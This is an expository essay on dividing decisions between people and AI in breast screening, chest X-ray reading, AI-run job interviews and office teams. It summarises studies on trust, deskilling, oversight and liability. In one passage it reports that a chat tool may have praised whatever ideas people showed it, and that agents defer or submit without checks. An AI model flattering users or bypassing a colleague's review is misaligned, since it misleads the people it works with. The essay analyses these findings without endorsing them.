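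Suppose one patient in ten has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that makes pneumonia four times as likely, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, or 31 per cent. The AI then reports a high risk because of the same shadow. She should stay at 31 per cent, because the report adds no new evidence. If she counts it as fresh evidence of equal strength, she multiplies the odds by four again and reaches 64 per cent. Even if she gives the report less weight than her own reading and only doubles the odds, she reaches 47 per cent, which is still far too high.

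Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best way to assign each case, using the AI's estimate to choose between a radiologist alone, the AI alone, and a radiologist who sees the estimate. Most cases were best left to either the radiologist or the AI alone. Many more would be best shared if radiologists correctly combined the AI's estimate with their own evidence, so training radiologists might change the result. Another possibility, raised in an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, is to train the AI on kinds of information that people are not already using.

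The finding seems to conflict with MASAI and PRAIM, where radiologists who had AI help found more cancers. Part of the explanation may be when the radiologists saw the AI's output and in which cases. PRAIM's software displayed a warning only after the radiologist had formed her own view, and only when its confidence was high. It showed no warning in uncertain cases. In the experiment, the chest radiologists also benefited from the AI's confident estimates, but its uncertain ones did harm. They also worked with an older chest X-ray model and did not have months of practice with it.

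### Predicting the best division of cases

A hospital can't test every way of dividing cases because there are too many. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose instead measuring how often people are right when they see each possible AI estimate. They tested this on fact-checking, where participants judged whether statements were true or false.

Suppose the AI gives a statement a 95 per cent chance of being true, and its estimates are accurate on average. Its answer would then be right 95 per cent of the time. If people who see this estimate are right only 88 per cent of the time (the figures for people here are invented), the AI should decide such cases alone. If the AI gives another statement a 55 per cent chance, and people who see that estimate are right 70 per cent of the time, a person should decide. Repeating this comparison for every estimate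 produces the best division of cases between people and the AI, and it doesn't require a theory of why people respond as they do.

The researchers first measured these responses and used them to predict how well five designs would work, then tested all five. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The best design let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people the uncertain cases along with the AI's estimate. The same design without the estimate worked almost as well. Nearly all the benefit came from choosing who decided each case, as in the chest X-ray study.

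When a person had to make every decision, as many laws require, participants did better if they saw the AI's estimates. A signal with three levels, like a traffic light, worked about as well as the exact percentages.

Like the radiologists, the fact-checkers gave the AI too little weight. The radiologists apparently had too little confidence in the AI, whereas the fact-checkers relied too much on their own judgement. A remedy that works for one group might therefore fail for the other. For example, showing radiologists the AI's track record could help, while fact-checkers may need to see their own track record.

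The method also shows how the division should change when the AI improves, without a new experiment on people. The participants worked with GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky calculate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, the best design would still give people a substantial, though much smaller, share of the statements. But it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide every statement.

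All this assumes that people respond to a given estimate in the same way whatever other cases they receive. That assumption held well enough in a short online experiment, but it may not hold for a radiologist who spends years reading cases that are difficult for the software. The researchers also counted every error equally, whereas a screening programme would have to weigh a missed cancer more heavily than a false alarm.

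### Authority and effort

People may also work less hard when the AI is good. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who can let either a person or an AI decide. The employer can set up the AI to choose what she would choose, while the person has his own preferences. But he can learn useful things about the options by making an effort, and he has less reason to do so if the AI will decide. An employer who needs that effort is therefore more likely to let him decide, even though he will sometimes choose what suits him rather than her.

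A simplified example shows why. Suppose the AI has the right to decide and uses it in 80 per cent of cases, leaving the rest to the person. If he cannot tell in advance which cases those will be, his research affects only one case in five, so it is worth a fifth as much as if he decided every case. Giving him the final decision restores only part of that value, because he can still accept the AI's recommendation without doing any research, and the better the recommendation, the less he loses by doing so. Athey, Bryan and Gans conclude that an employer may even invest less in making the AI reliable.

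The fact-checking experiment tested part of this idea. Participants put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, but this made their own judgement only slightly worse, and the benefit of the information outweighed that loss. In PRAIM, radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on an examination tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on one without a tag. They may have been careless with the tagged examinations, or they may have had less to look at.

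Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. In their main example, she gets 75 per cent of tasks right and the AI 65 per cent. If she hands over 100 tasks and checks none, 65 are right. If she spots half of the 35 errors and redoes those tasks with her usual accuracy, she gets about 13 of them right, for a total of 78. To match the 75 she would get right by doing every task herself, she has to spot at least 38 per cent of the errors.

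Checking takes time, however, and an error usually harms the worker less than it harms her employer. She may then rationally hand over the work without checking, although her employer would be better off if she did it herself. In the model, two workers who are almost equally good at spotting errors can behave in opposite ways, because a small difference decides whether checking is worth the effort. A better AI leads some workers to stop checking, which lowers the quality of the result. These results are theoretical, but they suggest that a programme should measure how many errors each single reader catches, as well as how accurate the AI is.

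### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on AI may become worse at working without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Colonoscopy and mammogram reading both depend on noticing small irregularities. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence for the benefits of AI in these two fields.

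Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres started to use AI for some examinations. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the change and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The doctors may have got used to relying on the software to detect growths. But the study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the workload could also explain some of the fall.

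MASAI could not detect such a loss. Its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with AI, so they spent about half their sessions on ordinary double reading. A programme that used AI for everyone would not give its radiologists that practice.

It would also change what they see. Among the women with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists found one cancer in about 5,000 examinations, so someone who read 5,000 of these a year, a normal workload for MASAI's radiologists, would find about one. Bainbridge's doubts about watching a display where almost nothing happens apply here. A programme could mix high-risk and low-risk cases in each radiologist's work, but radiologists would then lose some of the benefit of knowing which kind they were reading.

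In MASAI, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. If a programme kept this rule and gave most women a single reader, new radiologists could practise only on the few examinations that still had two readers.

### When no person read the image

In MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram and decided whether to recall the woman. Lång and colleagues regard this as a practical way to meet existing medical and legal requirements, and they consider the position of an AI that reads alone uncertain. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the tools the US Food and Drug Administration approves for clinical decisions also usually support a doctor rather than act alone.

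If the German programme stopped reading the examinations that its software tags as normal, a woman in this group who turned out to have cancer could not accuse a radiologist of overlooking it. She might sue the clinic or the organisation that chose the threshold, but they could answer that the arrangement finds more cancers overall. The manufacturer could argue that it had never promised to find every cancer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. The woman would still normally have to show that the software was defective, and a single missed cancer does not prove that. Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines on when AI may replace double reading, and they include the legal consequences among the questions to settle first.

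Keeping one radiologist to read each mammogram makes responsibility clearer, but not necessarily fairer. She may have only a few seconds for a mammogram that the software labels normal, and no colleague to catch what she misses. This resembles Green's worry about overseers who take the blame for a system they did not choose.

If a radiologist rejects an alert and the woman later develops cancer, a record may show that the software marked the right spot and the radiologist dismissed it. Radiologists who fear a lawsuit might therefore accept alerts they think are wrong. A programme could relieve them of this choice by sending every rejected alert to the consensus conference. In PRAIM, that would have added at most 1,156 cases to the 32,341 that the conferences discussed in the AI group, an increase of less than 4 per cent.

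## Job interviews by AI with a recruiter deciding

In breast screening, the software and the radiologist examine the same X-ray and can disagree about it. An employer can instead divide the work by stage, so that an AI agent gathers the information and a person judges it. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested this in *Voice AI in Firms* with about 70,000 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. An AI agent interviewed many of the applicants by phone, and human recruiters made every hiring decision.

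The agent did not recommend whom to hire, so the recruiters had no advice to follow or wrongly overrule. A bail judge who sees a risk score has to weigh it against her own view of the same risk, and a radiologist who sees an AI's estimate may count the same shadow twice, once from the scan and once through the estimate. A recorded interview gives the recruiter new information about the applicant, though she may still misjudge it.

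An agent can also make applicants easier to compare. If one recruiter asks about night shifts and another forgets, two equally suitable applicants will look different in their interview records. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) argue that this is the agent's main advantage, because its interviews vary less than those of many separate recruiters but still respond to what each applicant says.

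### What happened to the applicants

The recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions hires call-centre staff for large American and European companies. From March to June 2025, it randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI, or a choice between the two. The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. The AI and the recruiters followed the same guide, which covers up to 14 topics, from commuting to career goals, and leaves room for follow-up questions.

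Applicants then took a test of their English and analytical skills. A recruiter reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test scores before deciding whether to make an offer. When Jabarian and Henkel asked recruiters to predict the results, 61 per cent expected the AI's interviews to be worse than their own, and 48 per cent expected the people it interviewed to be less likely to stay in the job.

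| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 | |
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% more |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% more |
| Still in the job after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% more |

For every 10,000 applications, the AI interviews led to about 103 more offers and 80 more employees who stayed at least a month. These figures include applicants who refused to speak to the AI.

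In both groups, about 82 per cent of those who started work were still there after a month. This suggests that recruiters didn't make the extra offers by lowering their standards, which should have led more of the new staff to leave early. Of the people who accepted an offer, 73 per cent of those interviewed by the AI started work, compared with 69 per cent of those interviewed by a recruiter. Others failed the client company's checks or never turned up. The AI group may have done better because the AI asked more reliably about commuting and working hours, which can stop someone from taking up a job.

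Longer waits may also have played a part. Among successful applicants who applied online, those in the AI group typically waited 6.7 days between the interview and the offer, compared with 2.6 days in the other group. A recruiter can decide immediately after conducting an interview, but a recorded AI interview has to wait for a recruiter to review it. Less committed applicants may have found other work in the meantime. The AI reached people slightly sooner after they applied, but the whole process took a median of 22 days, compared with 19 in the other group.

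The savings were modest too, because wages in the Philippines are low. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an interview there costs $2.48 with a recruiter and between $1.30 and $3.03 with an AI, depending on the vendor's price. At the highest price the AI would never pay for itself. Their formula leaves out the time recruiters spend reviewing the AI's interviews.

Applicants in the two groups were about equally willing to recommend the firm, giving it 8.97 out of 10 after an AI interview and 8.84 after a human one. They found the AI less natural to talk to, yet 78 per cent of those who made a choice picked it. Its availability at any hour probably explains much of this preference. Black Enterprise's *24% Of AI-Generated Job Interviews Go Down After-Hours* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the interviews run by Ribbon, another company's system, take place between 10 p.m. and 2 a.m.

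The way PSG offered the choice may also have favoured the AI. If online applicants did not respond in time, the AI called them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. Of these applicants, 82 per cent chose the AI, compared with 69 per cent of those who came to a PSG office and were asked by a recruiter. People who chose the AI had somewhat lower test scores than those who chose a recruiter.

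### What the AI collected

Half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'. The median was nine topics for the AI and five for the recruiters.

Part of this gap reflects sensible behaviour by recruiters. They ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant failed to meet a requirement, such as living close enough to the office, while the AI did so in about 7 per cent. A recruiter who stops after two questions has covered few topics but has learned what he needed to know. The gap was much smaller in the share of interviews that covered at least eight topics with an engaged applicant and had a natural beginning and end, at 42 per cent for the AI and 39 per cent for the recruiters.

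Jabarian and Henkel also looked at how applicants spoke. In the recruiters' own interviews, applicants were more likely to get an offer if the conversation had more exchanges and they used a wider vocabulary, and less likely if they often said things like "uh-huh" or asked many questions. The AI's interviews had more of the features linked to offers and fewer of those linked to rejection. In Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*, Jabarian adds that human interviewers were slightly better at getting applicants to use complex sentences.

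Jabarian and Henkel conclude that the AI collected more information relevant to hiring. But they count information as relevant if it predicts recruiters' decisions, whether or not it predicts job performance. The increase in people who started work and stayed is better evidence that the AI interviews helped. Fewer questions from applicants might even be a loss, since an interview is also their chance to find out whether they want the job.

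### How recruiters weighed the interviews

Recruiters scored interviews from 1 to 3. They gave the AI's interviews an average of 2.01 and their own 1.90, mainly because fewer of the AI's interviews got the lowest score. But they relied less on the AI's interviews when deciding whom to hire.

Jabarian and Henkel measured this among applicants who came to PSG's offices, because recruiters there had to record their scores. When a recruiter had conducted the interview, applicants who scored one standard deviation higher on it were 10 percentage points more likely to get an offer, compared with 7 points when the AI had conducted it. For the English test, the increase was about 12 points after a recruiter's interview and 14 after an AI interview, though this difference is less certain.

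The shift away from the interview was concentrated among recruiters who said they normally considered interviews more important than tests. They may have trusted an interview less when they had not asked the questions themselves. But recruiters may also make up their minds during a call and then choose a score that fits. The score would then predict their decision well even if they had learned nothing extra from the conversation.

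In the human group, the recruiter who conducted the interview also judged it, while in the AI group a recruiter judged an interview conducted by the AI. Some of the benefit might therefore come from separating the interviewer from the judge rather than from using AI. PSG could have tested this by having some recruiters judge interviews conducted by their colleagues.

### Managers who overruled an older test

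Earlier research on a simpler technology suggests that the recruiters may have been wise to rely more on the English test. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test produced a recommendation on each applicant, which managers could overrule. In an early draft, they reported that testing increased the time new employees stayed by about 15 per cent.

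Managers who more often overruled the test hired people who left sooner, even when their applicants were similar. Hoffman, Kahn and Li concluded in the draft that these managers made exceptions because they were biased rather than because they knew more, and that companies could raise productivity by limiting such exceptions. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city made a similar mistake when they overrode the risk score.

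The researchers did not randomly assign managers to overrule the test more or less often. Managers at unpopular workplaces might overrule it more often because they are desperate for staff, and then lose those staff because the workplace is unpopular. A manager may also knowingly hire someone who will leave within a year but do excellent work until then.

PSG avoided this conflict by not giving its recruiters a recommendation. But they still had to combine the interview with the test scores, and the experiment doesn't show whether they gave each the right weight.

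### Other jobs and longer employment

Jabarian says in Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that current voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles. Call-centre work also suits a telephone interview because the job is mostly talking to strangers on the telephone. Such an interview is a much poorer guide to how someone would repair a lift or manage a department.

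Staying for a month is also a low standard, since someone who resigned after five weeks would still count as a successful hire. Jabarian and Henkel cite estimates that up to 60 per cent of American call-centre workers leave each year, and suggest similar turnover in the Philippines. In the 2026 version, they add that the hires' productivity did not decline. This makes it less likely that PSG hired more people of lower quality, but it isn't evidence that the AI interviews found better ones.

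Jabarian took an unpaid post as PSG's chief AI economist after the experiment, but he and Henkel had registered their plans in advance, and the firm had no role in the analysis. The result would still be more convincing if independent researchers repeated the experiment at another company, which nobody seems to have done yet. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on a different arrangement, in which applicants record their answers without an interviewer and AI can then assess the recordings.

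### Applicants who avoid AI, and applicants who use it

About 5 per cent of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI. Resistance may be greater elsewhere. In a survey by the recruitment software company Greenhouse, reported by Black Enterprise, 38 per cent of American job seekers said they had withdrawn from a hiring process because it included an AI interview. Interview length probably matters too. In an experiment described in *Better Together* (2025), only about 25 per cent of the applicants invited to a 30- to 40-minute AI interview completed it. If the people who drop out have other offers, the employer may lose some of its best candidates.

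Workable (2026), another software company, announced that only 222 people, or 0.1 per cent, asked for a person when its recruiting agent contacted them. That figure leaves out people who gave up. Of the applicants contacted, 63 per cent opened the conversation and 77 per cent of those finished it, so about half never completed it. Workable's chief revenue officer warned against concluding that applicants prefer a machine. He said that before the agent, they had usually received a form and then no reply.

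Some applicants may use AI to answer the interview questions. Something similar has already happened with cover letters. Radio Srebrenik's *AI preuzima zapošljavanje, svi gube*, a Bosnian report based on CNN's coverage, describes a study by the economists Galdin and Silbert of tens of thousands of applications on Freelancer.com. After ChatGPT appeared, the letters became longer and better written, but employers gave them much less attention because they no longer distinguished good applicants from bad ones.

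Interviews could lose their value in the same way if applicants read out answers that software has written for them. An agent that asks everyone about the same topics makes this easier, because applicants can prepare for those topics. Employers could bring applicants into an office, as PSG did with some of its applicants, or give more weight to a supervised test. Rejecting anyone who sounds artificial would be risky. In another Greenhouse survey, reported in TechRadar's *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'*, 89 per cent of hiring staff said they had turned away real applicants over their use of AI.

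### The same mistake with every applicant

In PSG's survey, 3.3 per cent of applicants interviewed by the AI felt their interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6.0 per cent of those interviewed by a recruiter. The 6.0 per cent represents only about twenty people, and 14 per cent of the applicants invited to the survey completed it. The survey also measures how people felt, so it can't show whether equally good men and women were equally likely to get an offer.

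Using the same software for every interview makes applicants easier to compare, but it can also repeat an error. An applicant whose regional accent one recruiter struggles to understand may do better with the next, but software that misunderstands the accent will do so in every interview at every company that uses it. Kathleen Creel, a co-author of a Stanford study that found signs of racial disparities in AI screening, calls this problem "algorithmic monoculture" in Money Talks News' *It’s a ‘Paradox’*. More than 60 of the 100 largest American companies are customers of HireVue, a platform that offers AI interviews, so one fault could affect someone's chances at many employers.

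Some failures of an AI interviewer are obvious. WBUR's *How AI is changing the job marketplace* (2025) describes a student, Kendiana Colin, whose AI interviewer got stuck after a few questions and kept repeating "vertical bar pilates". Technical problems with the AI cut short about 7 per cent of its interviews at PSG. Questions that the software skipped or answers that it misheard are harder to notice in a transcript. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) notes that an applicant may have an ability that an incomplete answer fails to show. A recruiter who reads only a score cannot tell whether the applicant lacks the ability or the answer was incomplete.

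### Whether the recruiter still decides

PSG's recruiters were well protected against losing real authority to the AI. The firm's own guide set the topics, the recruiters could listen to the whole conversation, and the test gave them information that did not come from the interviewer. But 43 recruiters handled 90 per cent of the applications, or about 1,400 each in three months. That is more than 20 per working day, although not all of these applicants completed an interview. Listening to 20 typical AI interviews would take over three hours, so a busy recruiter might be tempted to skim the transcripts instead.

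Recruiters elsewhere have given up more control, sometimes without noticing. In interviews reported in *Resume-ing Control* (2026), recruiters described letting AI draft the criteria for assessing candidates and summarise the conversations. One pasted the AI's notes into the candidate's file for the hiring manager, apparently with little checking. The manager had the right to decide but knew only what the AI had included in its notes. A law that only required a person to make the decision would not distinguish her from a recruiter who had heard the whole interview.

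The AI's choice of questions can shape the evidence even when a full recording exists. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) warns that AI interviewers in social surveys can introduce hidden assumptions when they reword questions or choose follow-ups. It recommends giving agents work where people can reverse their actions and inspect their errors. A recruiter can call an applicant back to ask a question the AI missed, but only if she realises it is missing.

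Software has the most influence when it also decides who gets an interview. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, examined 40 works on AI in recruitment and found none that established that software could safely make the final hiring decision. But an employer that keeps the final decision can still leave most of the rejections to software. Between May and November 2026, Workable's agent evaluated 1.2 million applications and selected about 350,000 for further contact. It in effect rejected the other roughly 850,000, unless a recruiter went back to them.

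## Office teams with an AI member

PSG's AI interviewed applicants and a recruiter then judged the recordings, so each had a separate part of the job. Office staff often work with AI on the same document at the same time, with no rule for who writes, who checks and who decides when it is finished. Researchers have begun to compare such teams with all-human teams, mostly on tasks such as developing product ideas and creating advertisements, where AI tends to help more than it does with decisions.

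### One person with AI against two without

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Procter & Gamble, a household goods company. New products there usually start with a very small team of commercial and technical staff. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees spent a day online working on real problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair of one commercial and one technical employee, and with or without a chat tool based on GPT-4.

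Each person or pair wrote down five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Experts then scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing how each one had been produced. The tool was not an AI agent, because it only wrote text on request, and people decided what to keep.

| | Proposals | Average quality, in standard deviations above one person without AI | Share in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
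| One person without AI | 154 | | 5.8% |
| Two people without AI | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI scored slightly higher than two people without it, though the difference could be due to chance. A company might therefore get proposals of similar quality from half the staff. But the pairs were a fairly weak comparison, because most partners hardly knew each other and worked together for a single day. Colleagues who have worked together for years might do better.

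Among people who had AI, working in pairs rather than alone made almost no difference to the average quality of proposals. It may have made more difference to the best proposals, since 15 per cent of pairs with AI reached the top tenth, compared with about 8 per cent of individuals with AI, though that gap narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Procter & Gamble cared most about outstanding ideas, so it has some reason to keep its pairs, though a company that needs many adequate proposals has less reason to use them.

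In an early draft, the researchers also reported that individuals with AI spent 16.4 per cent less time on the task than individuals without it, and that pairs with AI spent 12.7 per cent less. These figures are not among the main results in the published article.

People with AI wrote more than twice as much, and the length may have impressed the experts. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found no link between length and score among people without AI, but there could still be one among the much longer proposals written with it. The five initial ideas are better evidence, since they were also of higher quality with AI before anyone had developed them. Procter & Gamble gave money to the Harvard institute behind the study, and one of the researchers had been a paid consultant for the company.

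### Technical and commercial proposals

Companies pair people from different departments because each knows things the other does not. Without AI, technical staff working alone tended to propose technical solutions, and commercial staff proposed commercial ones. When both groups used AI, Dell'Acqua and colleagues could no longer tell them apart by how technical their proposals were.

Pairs using AI also produced more proposals that balanced technical and commercial ideas. Without AI, pairs' proposals tended to be either strongly technical or strongly commercial, perhaps because one partner dominated. A balanced proposal is not necessarily better, however, and the experts' scores did not depend on how technical a proposal was.

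The tool also helped employees who rarely worked on new products. Working alone with AI, they did about as well as pairs without AI that included someone who regularly did such work. Without AI, two inexperienced people working together did hardly better than one working alone. AI seems to have helped these employees more than an equally inexperienced colleague did.

AI did not help people choose between their ideas. Pairs without AI picked the best of their five ideas about half the time, compared with about 37 per cent for people with AI. The gap in quality between the best and worst idea was similar in all the groups, so the AI users' choice was probably not much harder. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the tool may have praised whatever people showed it, or that people knew ideas less well when they had developed them with AI. The ideas chosen with AI were still better on average,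 because the AI users had a better set to choose from.

This suggests that AI could help produce ideas and two people could then choose between them without it. None of the four groups worked this way, so the experiment does not show whether doing so would give better results.

Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the tool's sentences in their final proposals. They had all the formal authority, but the copied text does not show whether they checked it. Others used the tool to test their thinking and kept none of its sentences.

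### An agent that edits the same advertisement

At Procter & Gamble, people had to ask the AI for text and copy what they wanted. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) studied an agent that could change the work itself. In October 2024, they recruited 2,234 Americans online and paired each with either another person or an agent built on GPT-4o. The teams had 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report.

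Every ten seconds, software sent the agent the current picture, text and conversation. The agent could then send a message, rewrite the text, choose or generate a picture, or wait. Each partner could change the other's work at any time, but only the person could submit an advertisement, so the person made the final decision. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human, though almost 95 per cent of those with an agent realised they had one.

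People working with an agent each submitted 50 per cent more advertisements than people in human pairs. Teams of one person and an agent still produced fewer in total, about 5.8 advertisements on average compared with about 7.7 for two people. Replacing the second person with an agent saved that person's wages and made up for part of their output.

Some of the gain per person may come from the rules for submitting. In a team of two people, both had to confirm an advertisement, while a person with an agent could submit alone. Ju and Aral also acknowledge that they had no group of people working without a partner. Such people might also have made 5.8 advertisements each.

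People working with an agent sent 56 per cent more messages than people with a human partner and made 73 per cent fewer edits to the text themselves. A larger share of their messages was about the task, and a smaller share was social. They left about 58 per cent of the writing to the agent, whereas people in human pairs leave an average of 50 per cent to their partner. After someone praised the agent's work, its share of the writing rose by about seven percentage points over the next few minutes. People seem to have tried the agent out and then given it more to do, which is a sensible way to decide how much to trust it if they judged its work correctly.

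A separate group of 1,168 people rated the results on a seven-point scale. They rated text 0.32 points higher when one partner was an agent, and pictures 0.14 points lower. Ju and Aral suggest that two people can argue about a picture until they find one they both like, and that the agent was worse at this. The experiment did not test this explanation.

The texts of advertisements made with the agent were also more similar to each other. Dell'Acqua and colleagues noticed the same tendency in the proposals at Procter & Gamble. This may not matter to an advertiser that needs one good text, but one that wants to try many different messages would have less variety to test.

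Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where users saw them nearly five million times and clicked 7,546 times. The two kinds of team did about equally well. Advertisements made with an agent got an estimated 1 per cent fewer clicks per view, with a plausible range from about 6 per cent fewer to 4 per cent more.

The improvement in text was too small to matter much. An extra point in the text rating was associated with about 3.5 per cent more clicks per view, so a third of a point would correspond to roughly 1 per cent more. Better pictures were associated with a slightly lower cost per click, but that result could be due to chance. An employer who looked only at the text ratings would have overestimated the agent's value to the advertiser.

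People in human pairs who exchanged more social messages produced more advertisements, but people working with an agent who did so produced worse ones. Ju and Aral did not assign participants a way of talking, so the second result may only mean that less capable participants chatted more with the agent.

### Matching the agent's personality

The 1,258 people who worked with an agent were also part of a second study. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (2025), Ju and Aral instructed each agent to show randomly assigned high or low levels of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The participants had answered a ten-question survey about their own levels of the same traits.

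The rated quality of the advertisements fell most when extraverted people worked with a conscientious agent (by 0.39 standard deviations), conscientious people with an agreeable agent (0.29), and neurotic people with a conscientious agent (0.26). Some combinations helped. For example, conscientious people wrote better text with a conscientious agent. No combination had a statistically significant effect on how well people thought the team had worked together, so asking staff whether they like their agent might not reveal a bad match.

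In the three worst combinations, the agent questioned its partner slightly less and followed instructions slightly more than an agent with the opposite trait. That might explain part of the loss, since a partner who agrees too easily catches fewer mistakes. If so, employers could instruct every agent to object when it finds a problem, which would be simpler than testing staff and matching personalities.

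Ju and Aral corrected their results for the many combinations they tested. But two questions per trait give only a rough picture of personality, and a different model may respond differently to the same instruction. In *Pairit*, a paper on the software used in both studies, Ju and Aral (2026) disclose that they co-founded the company that develops the software.

### A prescribed way of working together

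Employers may want to tell staff how to divide work well with AI. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. The researchers work for Microsoft, and all the participants had its AI assistant, Copilot. In the first task, pairs had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the company.

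Half of the pairs could use Copilot however they liked. The other half had to meet by video call, discuss the plan aloud and then have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript. This method was meant to keep colleagues talking to each other instead of each using the AI separately.

Prescribing a method made the plans worse. Plans from pairs told to use the prescribed method scored 10.7 out of 22 on average, compared with 15.6 for pairs who followed their own methods. Each group had 97 pairs, and 26 of those told to use the prescribed method failed to produce a plan, compared with only four of those who followed their own.

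Many people never reached the joint draft. Of the 165 who reported what happened, 77 could not meet their partner online and another 51 met but did not use Copilot together. Only 37 followed the method as intended. Among pairs who finished a plan, even those who had followed the method scored lower (12.5) than the pairs left to work in their own way (17.2).

The plans had to name particular systems, data or people at Gap, or give figures. Copilot could include these details in a draft only if someone had mentioned them in the conversation. Under the prescribed method, teams spent part of the 30 minutes on a meeting and then left the writing to Copilot, the team member with the least information about the company.

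The experiment had serious flaws. The pairs with a free choice all worked in the morning and those with the prescribed method all worked in the afternoon, so tiredness could explain part of the gap. Farach and colleagues calculate that to explain all of it, the effect of tiredness would have to be almost three times as large as the largest found in earlier research. The AI model that graded the plans also favoured longer ones, and allowing for length reduced the gap by a third, to 3.3 points. The prescribed method probably did lower scores, but it is uncertain by how much.

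At Procter & Gamble, the employees with AI received a list of recommended prompts, but only 38 per cent used them. The others did just as well. Experienced staff may know their work well enough to find their own way of using a chat tool, so a company should test any method before making it compulsory.

### Calling the AI an intern

The second half of Gap's training day was about how people think of AI. The staff who had used the prescribed method learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner" and compared it to a smart intern. They also practised giving it context and improving its answers over several attempts. The others received ordinary training in Copilot's features. Everyone then worked alone on a reply to colleagues' concerns about privacy, jobs and AI's energy use.

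The first group scored 18.1 out of 20 and the second 17.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the first group, 77 per cent got full marks, compared with 62 per cent in the second, but Farach and colleagues chose to compare full marks only after seeing that most people had them. More than half of the first group submitted nothing, compared with 37 per cent of the second, so those who did may have been unusually keen, which could account for the first group's whole advantage.

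The training may not even have changed how people saw Copilot. Belief in AI as a thought partner rose in both groups, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Staff who had struggled with the prescribed method became more willing to experiment with AI. But they had started the afternoon's training with a lower opinion of it, and that opinion was probably just recovering.

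This evidence doesn't settle whether a company should present an agent as an employee or as a tool. The comparison to an intern came with practice in prompting, so nobody can separate the effects of the two. Farach and colleagues also did not measure whether people felt responsible for the result or caught the AI's mistakes, which are the main concerns about presenting an agent as an employee.

Calling an AI agent an intern or a colleague could plausibly make a manager check its work more or less carefully. A manager who thinks of the agent as an intern may explain the task properly and read the draft with suspicion. If she thinks of it as a colleague with its own job, she may assume it is responsible for its work and check less, which would leave nobody responsible.

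In Ju and Aral's advertising experiment, people who realised that their partner was an agent sent it more messages and kept more of the conversation on the task than those who didn't. This is weak evidence about the effects of mistaking an agent for a person, because only about one in twenty made that mistake, and they may have differed in other ways. An employer can avoid this mistake by clearly labelling the agent as software, whatever its job title.

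### More members and worse answers

Adding a knowledgeable member to a team can make its work worse if nobody has to act on what that member knows. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) examined this in 1,482 sessions with no human participants. One AI model, DeepSeek V3.2, played both the agent and its "human" colleagues, who differed only in their instructions. One had instructions to focus on the data, and the other on the research question and the strength of the evidence.

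The teams answered 38 questions about archaeological data. The agent alone scored 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.69 with one simulated colleague, 0.68 with the other, and 0.63 with both.

One task was to find the century in which copper reached its first peak. The simulated data specialist asked for broader evidence, but the agent did not have to respond before submitting its answer. It answered the 9th century BC, but the correct answer was the 35th. The specialist's request was useful but had no effect because the specialist could not stop the agent from submitting.

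Kotalwar and colleagues then had each team begin by writing a shared record of who knew what, whom to trust on which subject, how to divide the work and what evidence the answer needed. Each team also decided which actions required approval and who had to give it. With both additions, the team of three scored 0.76 instead of 0.63. Teams of two improved only slightly.

In the team of three, each addition scored lower alone than the two did together. The shared record alone brought the score to 0.69, and approvals alone, with the approvers fixed in advance by type of action, brought it to 0.64. A plausible reason is that the record helps a team choose the right person to approve an action, and the approval makes the others wait for that person's check.

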